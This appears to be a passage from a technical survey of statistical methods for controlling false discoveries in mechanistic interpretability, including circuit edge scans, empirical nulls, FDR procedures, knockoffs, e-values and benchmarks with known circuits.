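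*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shuffles the labels of the prompts and records the largest difference across features for each shuffle. The largest difference under the real labels, 31.55, then has to be large relative to these maxima. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation would have made the shuffled scores larger than the real ones, because under shuffled labels that standard deviation is mostly noise.

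When selection has several stages, the labels have to be shuffled before the first one. Shuffling only at the last stage would compare a set selected for its high score with sets that were not selected that way. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), each trial permutes the labels and then repeats the whole search, which computes attribution scores, shortlists 192 heads, narrows them to a pool of 48, and chooses and patches the final set. None of the 99 trials matched the real result, which gives p = 0.01.

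Changing the tokens in the source prompt can show what information a patch transfers. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models examples of a pattern such as A-B-A, made of arbitrary tokens, and asked them to complete another. With one example, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time. Patching in the activations of selected heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 88%. The patch might have just delivered the answer token, so Wessel also patched in activations from prompts with the same rule but different tokens. For the heads that seem to carry the rule, accuracy in Llama 3.1-8B was 83% with either patch. The different-token patch achieved only 69% of the original effect in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3-4B, so in those models the heads apparently also carry information about the particular tokens.

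### Chance alignment in the weights

Some scores are simple enough that one can derive their chance distribution. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every possible connection in GPT-2 small from its weights alone. (This is not the Wang of the indirect-object study.) A component writes to the residual stream through a matrix W, and a later component reads from it through a matrix R. Their coupling coefficient, which generalises a score that Elhage and colleagues introduced for pairs of heads, is

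C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the reader ignores every direction that the writer uses, RW is zero and so is C. In general, C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, one for each pair of a writing direction and a reading direction, with more weight on the stronger directions. A neuron reads along one direction and writes along one, so for two neurons C is just the absolute cosine of an angle. Two heads get three coefficients, because the first can feed the second's query, key or value. The 9,504 pairs of heads therefore give 28,512 candidate edges.

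The chance level follows from a short argument. Take any fixed direction in the 768-dimensional stream and rotate the other component's directions at random. The squared cosines between a direction and 768 perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random rotation favours none of the axes, so each squared cosine averages 1/768. A weighted average of such terms has the same mean. Hence

E[C²] = 1/d,

where d is the width of the stream, whatever the two matrices are. The variance also has an exact formula, so every pair gets a standardised score,

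z = (C² − 1/d) / √Var[C²].

In a randomly initialised GPT-2, about 2% of head pairs have a z of 2 or more and about 2% have a z of −2 or less, as the theory predicts. After training, the proportions are very different.

| Channel into the reading head | z of 2 or more | z of −2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

On average over the three channels, 47% of the candidates are significantly more aligned than chance. Many others are less aligned than chance, with one head reading almost at right angles to what the other writes. This is convincing evidence that training organises the weights, but the test is useless for selecting edges because it would select nearly half of the candidates. The null hypothesis of random orientation is false for most pairs in a trained network, much like the null hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero.

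### Theoretical and empirical nulls

Statisticians had already met this problem in genetics. Efron (2004), in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, used data on 1,391 HIV patients to test whether each of six drugs causes mutations at each of 74 sites in the virus, a total of 444 tests. In theory, the z-scores of drug-site pairs with no effect follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which Efron calls the theoretical null. But the central peak of the 444 scores, presumably made up of uninteresting pairs, had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. The empirical null is a normal distribution fitted to that peak.

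This seemingly small difference changes which findings survive. Based on a smooth curve through the data, the expected number of scores in a narrow bin around −3 is about 6.4. The theoretical null accounts for 0.62 of them and the empirical null for 3.90. A drug–site pair in that bin therefore has an estimated probability of being uninteresting of about 10% under the theoretical null and 61% under the empirical null. With a cut-off of 10%, the theoretical null yields 53 findings and the empirical null 35.

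Efron's main explanation for the wide peak is that unmeasured factors, such as a patient's age or earlier treatment, shift many scores a little. Shuffling doesn't reproduce this widening. When Efron randomly re-paired the patients' drug records with their mutation records, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.965, further from the observed 1.20 than the theoretical value is. Shuffling also breaks the link between the drugs and the unmeasured factors, so the resulting null distribution omits the shifts that widen the real scores.

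The empirical null relies on the assumption that real effects are rare. Efron assumes that they make up at most 10% of cases and calculates that they could then widen the central peak to no more than 1.04. Nearly 30% of the pairs would have to be real to explain a width of 1.20, so someone who finds 30% plausible has no reason to abandon the theoretical null.

### Selecting edges at a 5% false discovery rate

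Wang fits an empirical null to the coupling coefficients. Heads in nearby layers share more structure than heads far apart, so each edge is compared only with edges of the same channel that span the same number of layers. GPT-2 has three channels and eleven possible distances, which makes 33 such groups, or strata. Within a stratum, the score of an edge is

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the coefficients from their median, and the factor 1.4826 turns it into a standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve. Medians barely react to a few extreme values. When Wang used the mean and the ordinary standard deviation instead, the strongest couplings inflated the estimated spread by up to five times, and 61% of the selected edges disappeared.

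Wang then converts each z into a p-value using the upper tail of the normal distribution and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each channel at a false discovery rate of 5%. This selects 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate edges, or 3.7%. With a second robust measure of spread, the procedure selects 987 edges, all but one of which were also in the first set.

The 47% and the 3.7% come from the same data, but the claim changed from "more aligned than two random heads" to "exceptionally aligned for two trained heads at this distance". The empirical null thus works much like the minimum effect size δ, except that the bulk of the scores sets the threshold. If most pairs at some distance really do communicate, the method will include them in the null and report only the extremes. Wang accepts this for the token embeddings, which nearly every head reads, and selects no edges there.

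The 5% also depends on the shape of the curve. The median and the MAD describe the centre of the distribution, but the cut-offs lie far from it, at a z of about 3. If the scores of ordinary pairs have a heavier tail than a bell curve, more than 5% of the selected edges will be ordinary.

### Coupling and influence

If the assumptions hold, no more than about 53 of the 1,051 edges should be pairs with ordinary coupling. This figure does not measure how many edges carry a causal effect, because the calculation uses only weights and never runs the model on text. Two heads may be strongly coupled even though the first writes nothing relevant during the task or the second attends to a different position. A head with a large output can also influence a later head despite weak alignment, because C ignores the overall size of both matrices. Wang therefore describes the map as one of potential connectivity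 and leaves it to other methods to measure what actually passes between heads.

A false discovery on this map is an ordinary pair reported as unusual. In a path-patching study, it is a pair reported as influential although its effect is below δ. Converting one false discovery rate into the other requires patching a sample of the selected edges, which Wang did not do.

Wang did run ablations. A clustering algorithm used the selected edges to divide most of the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. To test this ability, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again and measured how much better it predicted the second block. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their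 averages removed 94.7% of the improvement. Doing the same to five random sets of 30 heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the community, removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%. Replacing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and replacing only the other 25 removed 72.9%, so the community seems to include backups that a search for individual induction heads would miss.

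This is good evidence that the community matters for copying. However, the evidence is about the heads as a group, because ablating a head removes its influence along all its edges, including those that weren't selected. None of the 1,051 edges was tested individually. Wang also chose this community because its function was already known, and the functions of the other four have not been established.

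### Matched random heads

Removing 30 of 144 heads might ruin copying no matter which heads are removed, so random sets are ablated as a control. The concern was justified in GPT-Neo-125M. Ablating the community destroyed all of the model's copying ability, but layer-matched random sets destroyed 97.1% of it, and random sets drawn from outside the community without regard to layer destroyed 63.5%, so Wang does not count this model as evidence. Layer matching can also fail when layers have too few heads outside the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community held 443 of the 1,024 heads, and half of the heads in each layer-matched set had to come from the community itself. Those sets destroyed 90.5% of the copying ability, while sets of the same size from outside the community destroyed 2.9%.

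The number of random sets also matters. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) examined heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They selected 12 sets of 100 heads by how much the heads attended to the relevant part of the image, varying the details of the measure. They tested each set with steering and masking. Steering forces the heads to attend to one region, to test whether the answer changes to reflect that region. Masking stops the heads from attending to the image, to test whether the model's answers depend on those heads.

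None of the 12 sets steered the model better than layer-matched random sets. Single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so a study that drew only one could have reached almost any conclusion. Kadir and Sonntag point to two other papers from 2026 that drew only one. When masked, however, two of the 12 sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above 250 random sets. To check for general damage, Kadir and Sonntag also masked whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. These scored at most 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the selected heads.

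The number of random sets in the null distribution limits how small a p-value can be. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, which rises to 0.57 after Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons. With 250 sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.004, or 0.048 after correction, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Edges have few matched controls. The natural controls for the edge from head 7.9 to head 9.9 are the other 143 edges from layer 7 to layer 9, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.007. That is too coarse for a scan of 9,500 pairs, so a researcher has to pool edges from different layers or fit a curve to their scores, as Wang did. Some of the controls may also be real edges, which would make the comparison stricter, but only slightly if real edges are as rare as in the running example.

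### What a head ablation measures

No control can correct for ablating the wrong component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in an existing program for GPT-2 small. An attention layer places the outputs of its twelve heads side by side, 64 numbers each, and multiplies all 768 by an output matrix. Removing one head requires setting its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication, but the program zeroed 64 numbers afterward, when each was already a mixture of all twelve heads. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the wrong and the correct version had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

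Huang then used the correct version on a simple copying task, in which the model sees four common words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these right, but it got none right on a second task, adding two small numbers. Accuracy is a poor measure for both tasks. On the additions it is already zero and can't fall further, and on the copying task a head can substantially affect the model's confidence without changing its answer. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, in nats.

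To keep chance from inflating the measured effects, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the 200 copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers as the five. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412, so p = 0.001 for both.

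Comparing the top five heads with five random ones rules out luck, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. The heads ranked almost the same on both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. When heads differ this consistently, the top five will beat random ones whatever the reason, which could be that the model needs the top five for everything. Four of the five are in the first two layers, and none is among the five induction heads that Wang identified in the same model, though on a different copying test.

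Huang checked for this by ablating the same heads during addition. Ablation hurt copying by only 0.139 nats more than addition, so about two-thirds of the damage also appeared on a task with nothing to copy. The difference for random heads averaged 0.011 but varied widely, and p was 0.078. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. The smaller model DistilGPT2 did show a specific effect, with a difference of 0.492 and p = 0.001. For GPT-2 small, there is good evidence that these five heads influence copying, but not that they are specialised for it. Huang did not repeat the experiment with mean ablation, so part of the influence may be a side effect of zero ablation.

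## Procedures that limit false discoveries across many candidates

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses p-values to select which edges to report, but its 1995 guarantee covers only independent tests. Tests of edges in the same network are rarely independent. For example, heads 7.9 and 8.6 both feed head 9.9, so both edges will look strong if the output is very sensitive to head 9.9 on the sampled sentences. Tests of edges with no head in common can also be dependent, because researchers usually run them on the same sentences.

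### Why independence matters

Fithian and Lei (2020), in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, split the false discovery rate into one contribution from each absent edge:

FDR = Σ E[V_i / max(R, 1)].

Here V_i is 1 if the procedure reports absent edge i and 0 otherwise, and R is the length of the list. Let R₀ be the length the list would have if edge i had a p-value of 0. If the procedure reports edge i anyway, lowering its p-value to 0 changes nothing, so R = R₀. The procedure therefore reports the edge exactly when p_i ≤ qR₀/m, and the edge then contributes 1/R₀. If p_i is independent of the other p-values, this happens with probability at most qR₀/m, so the average contribution is at most

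(qR₀/m) × (1/R₀) = q/m.

Summing over the m₀ absent edges gives an FDR of at most q × m₀/m. In the running example, 9,405 of the 9,500 candidates are absent, so the procedure at q = 5% has an FDR of at most 4.95%.

With dependent tests, R₀ varies with p_i and the argument fails. The harm depends on the direction of the dependence. If the other p-values tend to be small whenever p_i is small, a false edge mostly gets onto long lists, where it makes up a small share of the claims. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the original guarantee still holds under a condition of this kind, called positive regression dependence. Roughly, a larger p-value for an absent edge must make it more likely that the other p-values are large too. A false edge does more harm if it gets in mainly when the list is short, because it then makes up a larger share of the claims.

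Edge scans generally don't meet the condition. One-sided tests on normally distributed scores meet it if no scores are negatively correlated, but any negative correlation violates it, as Fithian and Lei point out. For two-sided tests, any correlation violates it. A test of |θ| > δ is two-sided because an edge can raise or lower the logit difference.

Correlated tests also tend to produce false claims in clusters, so even where the condition holds, one study may report no false claims and another may report dozens.

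### The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction

Benjamini and Yekutieli also found a correction that works under any dependence whatsoever. The researcher runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q/L instead of q, where

L = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m ≈ ln m + 0.58.

For 9,500 tests, L is about 9.74, so a target of 5% means running the procedure at 0.51%. A researcher who runs it at 5% without the correction, and doesn't know how the tests depend on each other, can guarantee only that the FDR is at most 49%.

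The table applies three procedures to the running example, assuming that average effects follow a bell curve and that the 95 real edges are equally strong. The original test is the hypothetical one that detects 80% of real edges at p < 0.05.

| Procedure at 5% | p-value limit for a list of 76 | Real edges found with the original test | Sentence pairs needed to find 76 real edges |
|---|---|---|---|
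| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.0004 | about 11 | 2.4 times as many |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.00004 | 1 or 2 | 3.1 times as many |
| Bonferroni | 0.000005 | about 4 | 3.7 times as many |

The corrected procedure can do worse than Bonferroni because its limits for the first nine ranks are stricter than Bonferroni's single limit. It helps only when the list is long. The last column shows that moving from Benjamini–Hochberg to the fully general guarantee requires about 30% more sentence pairs, which is easy to manage in a small network where a researcher can generate as many sentences as needed. Researchers who study patients or animals can rarely add data so easily, and many use the uncorrected procedure where no theorem covers it. Fithian and Lei attribute this partly to a widespread belief that, under the kinds of dependence that arise in practice, the procedure is more often too strict than too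 lenient.

One procedure applies when the researcher knows at least part of the dependence between the test statistics, such as the correlations between normally distributed scores. It calibrates a separate threshold for each hypothesis so that each contributes at most q/m to the false discovery rate, where q is the target rate and m is the number of hypotheses. Versions of it report at least as many findings as the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, and usually far more.

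In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to edges between biological neurons. Using existing recordings of brain activity in the worm *C. elegans*, they tested all 6,320 directed edges among 80 neurons, separately for each time lag, at an FDR of 10%. They chose this correction because their p-values came from overlapping stretches of the recordings and from one shared statistical model. Standard errors that ignored the overlap would have overstated significance by a factor of three. No FDR procedure can fix that problem, so they had to correct the p-values first.

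Edges selected with FDR control need not be physical connections. A pair of neurons with an anatomical connection had a 58% chance of scoring higher than a pair without one, barely above the 57.6% for plain correlation. Against a map that other researchers had made by stimulating neurons, the chance was 64%. Both maps are incomplete, and wiring need not match activity, so these figures are not error rates. The procedure limits false claims of statistical coupling between observed neurons, but unobserved neurons can also produce such coupling.

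### Storey's estimate of the share of true nulls

Since the actual FDR is at most q × m₀/m, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is stricter than necessary when many candidates are real. The statistician John Storey proposed estimating the share of true nulls, m₀/m, from the large p-values. Real edges rarely have a p-value above, say, λ = 0.5, while absent edges exceed it half the time, so

estimated share = (number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ)).

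The researcher then runs the procedure at q divided by this estimate. If half of the 9,500 edges were real, the plain procedure at 5% would have an actual FDR of 2.5%, and Storey's version could run at 10%. With 95 real edges, about 4,700 p-values exceed 0.5 and the estimate is 99%, so dividing by it barely raises the 5% level.

Dependence threatens Storey's method more than the plain procedure. Suppose an unusual sample of sentences shifts the p-values of absent edges downward together, so that only 30% exceed 0.5. The estimated share of absent edges falls to 59%, and the procedure runs at 8.4% instead of 5%, so it becomes more lenient when small p-values are least trustworthy. Fithian and Lei warn that the estimate can fail badly under dependence. An empirical null, fitted to the bulk of the scores, may correct for part of such a shift, but it relies on real effects being rare, and Storey's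 method gains least when they are.

Testing against a minimum effect size also removes much of the benefit. If the null hypothesis is |θ| ≤ δ and most absent edges have effects much smaller than δ, their p-values cluster near 1. The count above λ is then too high, and the estimated proportion of true nulls often exceeds 100%. This error is conservative, but the researcher gains no power.

### Arcs in learned causal graphs

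All the procedures so far need a p-value for each edge, but many search algorithms return only a finished graph. Researchers who learn causal graphs from data faced this problem well before interpretability researchers did. Listgarten and Heckerman (2007), in *Determining the Number of Non-Spurious Arcs in a Learned DAG Model*, wanted to know which fragments of HIV provoke a reaction through which of a patient's immune molecules. They represented each such relation as an arc, or directed edge, and estimated the share of false arcs in a learned graph.

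Their method treats the search algorithm as a black box. The researcher runs it on the real data and counts the arcs, N. The researcher then shuffles the values of each variable across patients, which destroys its relation to its possible causes, and searches again for arcs leading into that variable. If Q rounds of shuffling produce N₁, …, N_Q arcs, the estimate is

FDR ≈ [(1 + N₁ + … + N_Q) / Q] / N.

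For example, if the real data yield 200 arcs and ten shuffled data sets yield 99 in total, the estimated number of false arcs is (99 + 1)/10 = 10, and the estimated false discovery rate is 10/200, or 5%. The added 1 prevents an estimate of zero when there are too few shuffles. This method estimates the error rate among arcs that one particular algorithm selected, but doesn't guarantee that the rate stays below a target.

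Listgarten and Heckerman tested the method on artificial data from graphs whose arcs they knew, including a standard medical network with 37 variables and 46 arcs, and found its estimates reasonably accurate. A Bayesian alternative, which averages over possible graphs according to their probability given the data, was also reasonably accurate but took far more computation. It also needs a setting for how strongly to favour sparse graphs, and the value that predicted new data best did not give the best estimate of the number of true arcs.

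They reject two shortcuts that resemble methods used in circuit research. The first measures confidence in an arc by how often it reappears when the search is repeated on resampled data. An algorithm that always adds every possible arc would give every arc a perfect score. The second scores an arc by how much the fit worsens when that arc is removed from a graph containing all the others. On their data, this gave many real arcs low scores and made the FDR estimates inaccurate. Ablating one head at a time misses backup heads for a similar reason.

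In principle, the shuffling method would suit circuit-search algorithms, which also return a set of edges without p-values. The method would require data on which the same network has no real edges for the task, but which otherwise resemble the algorithm's usual input. Shuffling a column of patient records comes close to producing such data, but there is no equally simple way to do so for patching, where each edge has a definite effect on every input.

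### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of variables that serve as controls. The statisticians Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced them in 2015 for deciding which of many variables help to predict an outcome. Each copy has the same correlations with the other variables as its original, but whoever builds it doesn't look at the outcome. The researcher fits one model to all the originals and copies together and computes, for each variable j,

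W_j = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|.

If a variable tells us nothing about the outcome beyond what the others do, exchanging it with its copy makes no difference, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore indicates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. The knockoff+ rule reports all variables with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t that satisfies

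(1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) ≤ q.

This keeps the FDR at or below q, provided that the copies are exchangeable with the originals. It doesn't require p-values, and it allows any dependence among the variables.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the rule to features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This autoencoder produces 32,768 features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, ran the model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and used logistic regression to predict whether each sentence was positive or negative. At a target FDR of 10%, the rule selected 129 features with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158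 or less.

The weak point is how Enkhbayar made the copies. Exact knockoffs require the joint distribution of all 512 features, which is unknown, so Enkhbayar drew the copies from a multivariate normal distribution with the same averages and, apart from a small adjustment for stability, the same correlations. Sparse features are far from normal. One of the top ten was active on only 5% of the sentences and zero on the rest, while a normal copy takes a different nonzero value on every sentence, often a negative one. A regression can distinguish the two even if the feature is irrelevant, so exchanging them does make a difference and the 10% guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal surrogate in the abstract but elsewhere claims a guarantee that doesn't assume normality or any other particular distribution.

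The actual error rate could be above or below 10%. As a rough check, 203 of the 383 features that the rule did not select had a positive W and 180 had a zero or negative one. This is mildly reassuring because it is close to the even split expected by chance, but most of these values are small, and the guarantee depends on the balance of signs among the values largest in magnitude. A better check would be to add artificial features with the same sparse shape but no relation to sentiment, and count how many the rule selects.

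Other evidence in the paper is weaker than it looks. The average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest, but any rule that selects the largest values produces a gap. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used to fit it, and the paper attributes it to the selected features in one place and to all 512 features and their copies in another. Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of features not selected carry no signal about sentiment. That doesn't follow, because a feature that carries signal can fail the test if the signal is weak or a correlated feature carries the same information.

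Above all, each of the 129 claims links a feature to a label that people gave to a sentence. This doesn't mean that the feature influences another component, or even that Pythia uses it. Features of a network with random weights might pass the same test, since probes could detect sentiment in a randomised BERT. Replacing the label with the activation of a later component would still only establish an association, whereas researchers can test for influence directly by intervening on the network.

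### Redundant edges in published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) was one of the first attempts to apply formal hypothesis tests to whole circuits. It tested six published circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from a program, so their circuits were known. The other four were the indirect-object circuit and a circuit for comparing years, both in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and for completing Python documentation, both in toy models.

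Two of Shi and colleagues' three strict tests concern the circuit as a whole. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. The independence test checks whether the model's performance without the circuit still depends on the intact model's performance. Both compiled circuits passed both tests. Of the other four circuits, the induction circuit passed only the independence test, and the rest passed neither. A circuit passes these tests if the data show no difference or no dependence, so a bad circuit could also pass if there are too few examples. They note that they did not study how often this happens.

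The minimality test concerns single edges. For an edge e in a circuit C, with task score s, it measures the average change caused by removing the edge,

δ(e, C) = E|s(C) − s(C without e)|.

To measure how much removing an unnecessary edge would change the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the added edges, and recorded the change. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits. The null hypothesis for each edge they tested was that removing it changed the score more than at least 90% of these random removals did. They counted the edge as unnecessary if the test rejected this hypothesis, after a Bonferroni correction for all the edges tested in the circuit.

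The induction circuit, the documentation circuit and the compiled circuits passed, but both circuits in GPT-2 contained unnecessary edges. By removing the least important edges first, Shi and colleagues could delete about 50% of the edges in the year-comparison circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

The test limits the risk of calling a necessary edge unnecessary. It does not limit how many unnecessary edges remain in a circuit that passes, so these percentages do not imply false discovery rates of 50% and 20%. An edge can also be removable but still real, if another edge does the same job. The result also depends on the random additions. In the toy model for documentation, these had almost no effect, so nearly any edge would look necessary by comparison. That circuit passed, but Shi and colleagues could still remove a few of its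 edges without affecting faithfulness.

### Stopping early

Most p-values are calculated on the assumption that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who checks a 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has a false positive rate of about 14%, and the rate rises with more checks. Stopping early this way is easy in patching experiments, because the results come in one sentence pair at a time.

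E-values allow such monitoring. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, no matter when the researcher looks or stops. A confidence sequence keeps every value of the unknown quantity that the gambler has bet against without yet reaching 20. With at least 95% probability, it contains the true value at every point in the experiment, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has this guarantee for only one sample size.

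Certified Interventional Fidelity, the method of Asiaee, applies this to patching. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, each observation Y is the share of the clean logit difference that a patch recovers,

Y = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The bounds keep a single observation from bankrupting the gambler. To test whether the average recovery could be m, the gambler's capital after n pairs is

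K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m)),

where each stake λ depends only on earlier results and is at most a half in size. In Asiaee's largest circuit, 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average. Against m = 0.90, a full stake then multiplies the capital by about 1.036 per pair, which reaches 20 after some 85 pairs. The experiment took 102, because the stakes started at zero.

The simpler alternative uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the observations lie between 0 and 1. After 2,000 pairs, it gives a margin of 0.070 on either side of the average. The margin would be 0.030 if the sample size were fixed in advance, but it must be wider to allow unlimited monitoring. The betting method also allows unlimited monitoring, but its margin is about 0.005 because it takes advantage of how little the recoveries vary. With Hoeffding's method, Asiaee needed 1,875 pairs to certify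 a recovery of 90% for the 13 heads and could not certify 95% within 2,000.

The researcher may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee mixes these with ordinary draws and reweights the results so that the average still reflects the original distribution of interventions. This helps find failures but can slow certification. For one pruned image classifier, it raised the number of trials needed for certification from 64 to 131.

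These certificates apply to a set of heads as a whole. A circuit of only three heads recovered 96.4%, and 110 pairs were enough to certify 90% for it, so the certificate for the 13 heads is no evidence that the other ten belong in the circuit. Claims about individual components require a scan, for which Asiaee uses Bonferroni, giving each of K candidates an error budget of δ/K. With Hoeffding's method, this widens the margin only modestly, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the budget. For 9,500 candidates and 2,000 pairs, it grows from 0.070 to 0.084, which is still far too wide for most single edges because their effects are small.

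### False discovery control with e-values

The FDR control that Asiaee plans as the next step would rely on e-values. The method, called e-BH, sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(qk). It then reports the top k hypotheses. The proof is even shorter than the one for p-values. If the method reports R edges, every edge on the list has an e-value E_i of at least m/(qR), so an absent edge on the list contributes

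1/R ≤ qE_i/m.

E_i averages at most 1 for an absent edge, so each absent edge contributes at most q/m on average. This bound doesn't require independence, so the guarantee holds even when edges share heads, sentences or anything else.

This generality reduces power. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested e-BH at Google DeepMind on claims about a generative model's behavior, such as how often it draws orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. When language models searched for such patterns without statistical control, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. Adding e-BH with a target of 10% brought the FDR close to the target, but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries.

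Part of the loss arises because e-BH needs the number of hypotheses, or an upper limit on it, in advance. A researcher who allows for 200 hypotheses but tests only 50 must meet an e-value threshold four times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues developed DISCO to use the number actually tested. In exchange, the researcher must stop testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a preset cap or after a preset number of rounds, and must choose what to test next using only a coarse summary of the evidence so far. Among the methods they compared that carry the same guarantee, DISCO found the most true patterns. It is less useful for an ordinary scan of edges, because the architecture fixes the number of candidates.

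For edges, the usefulness of e-BH depends on where the e-values come from. Madras and colleagues convert p-values with the formula E = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. To report 76 of 9,500 edges at 5%, e-BH requires e-values of at least 2,500. The p-values must then be no larger than 0.00000004 if κ is 0.5, or about 0.000013 with the most favourable κ. The Benjamini–Yekutieli limit is less strict, at 0.00004, so a researcher who already has valid p-values from a fixed sample should use that correction instead.

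The case for e-BH is stronger when the e-values come directly from betting, as they would in Asiaee's method. If capital grows at a steady rate, reaching 2,500 takes 2.6 times as many sentence pairs as reaching 20, the threshold for a single test. Bonferroni would require a capital of 190,000 for every edge, which takes 4.1 times as many pairs as a single test. In a scan of thousands of edges, e-BH would need considerably fewer pairs than Bonferroni, and the researcher could watch the results throughout, but Asiaee has not yet run such a scan.

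## Cases in which the true connections are known

The procedures so far all rest on statistical assumptions. Running a method on validated cases, which are edges whose status researchers already know, is a more direct way to measure how often it is wrong. Networks built to contain a known circuit provide the most certain cases. Exact interventions on ordinary networks are the next best source, since each one determines the size of a single effect and can expose errors in scores that take less compute. Circuits that people traced by hand are the least certain, because the tracing may contain mistakes.

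### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations compute a value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A "select" operation and an "aggregate" operation together function as an attention head. The first determines which positions each position takes information from, and the second averages a value over them.

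One program that Tracr can compile returns, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

1. It lists the program's variables and the values each can take. The main one here is 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, so that no two variables overlap.
3. It builds an MLP that reads the token and writes the 1 or 0.
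4. It builds a head, in a later layer, that attends equally to all positions so far and averages the ones and zeros.
5. It sets the remaining weights to zero.

The edge from the MLP to the head is real because the head reads the dimensions that the MLP writes. A connection that the program doesn't use has an effect of exactly zero, so zero effect is a sensible null hypothesis for networks compiled from programs, though not for trained ones.

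The drawback of compiled networks is that they are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that no features share dimensions. A search method could do well on such networks by exploiting the zeros.

### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues built the InterpBench benchmark to provide networks with known circuits but realistic weights. It contains 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent. Eighty-five follow circuits from Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

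The training method is called strict interchange intervention training. It starts by assigning each head and MLP of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, whereas a compiled one usually has one or two, so some heads remain idle. Each training step draws two inputs, a base b and a source s, and applies three penalties:

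- **Behaviour.** The network runs on b, and the penalty grows with the distance between its output and the correct one.
- **Interchange.** One component of the compiled network takes its value on s while everything else runs on b. The matching component of the new network gets the same treatment, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two outputs.
- **Strictness.** One idle component takes its value on s, and the penalty grows with the distance between the output and the correct output for b.

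An earlier method, interchange intervention training, used only the first two penalties. Gupta and colleagues illustrate its weakness with the function 3x + 2. In a version of their example, the network adds three components, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, and only A has an assigned role. The output is right for every x. If A takes its value from s, the output becomes 3s + 2, as it should, so the first two penalties are zero. But replacing B alone changes the output by s − x, even though B has no assigned role. The strictness penalty discourages such effects.

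### Checking the labels

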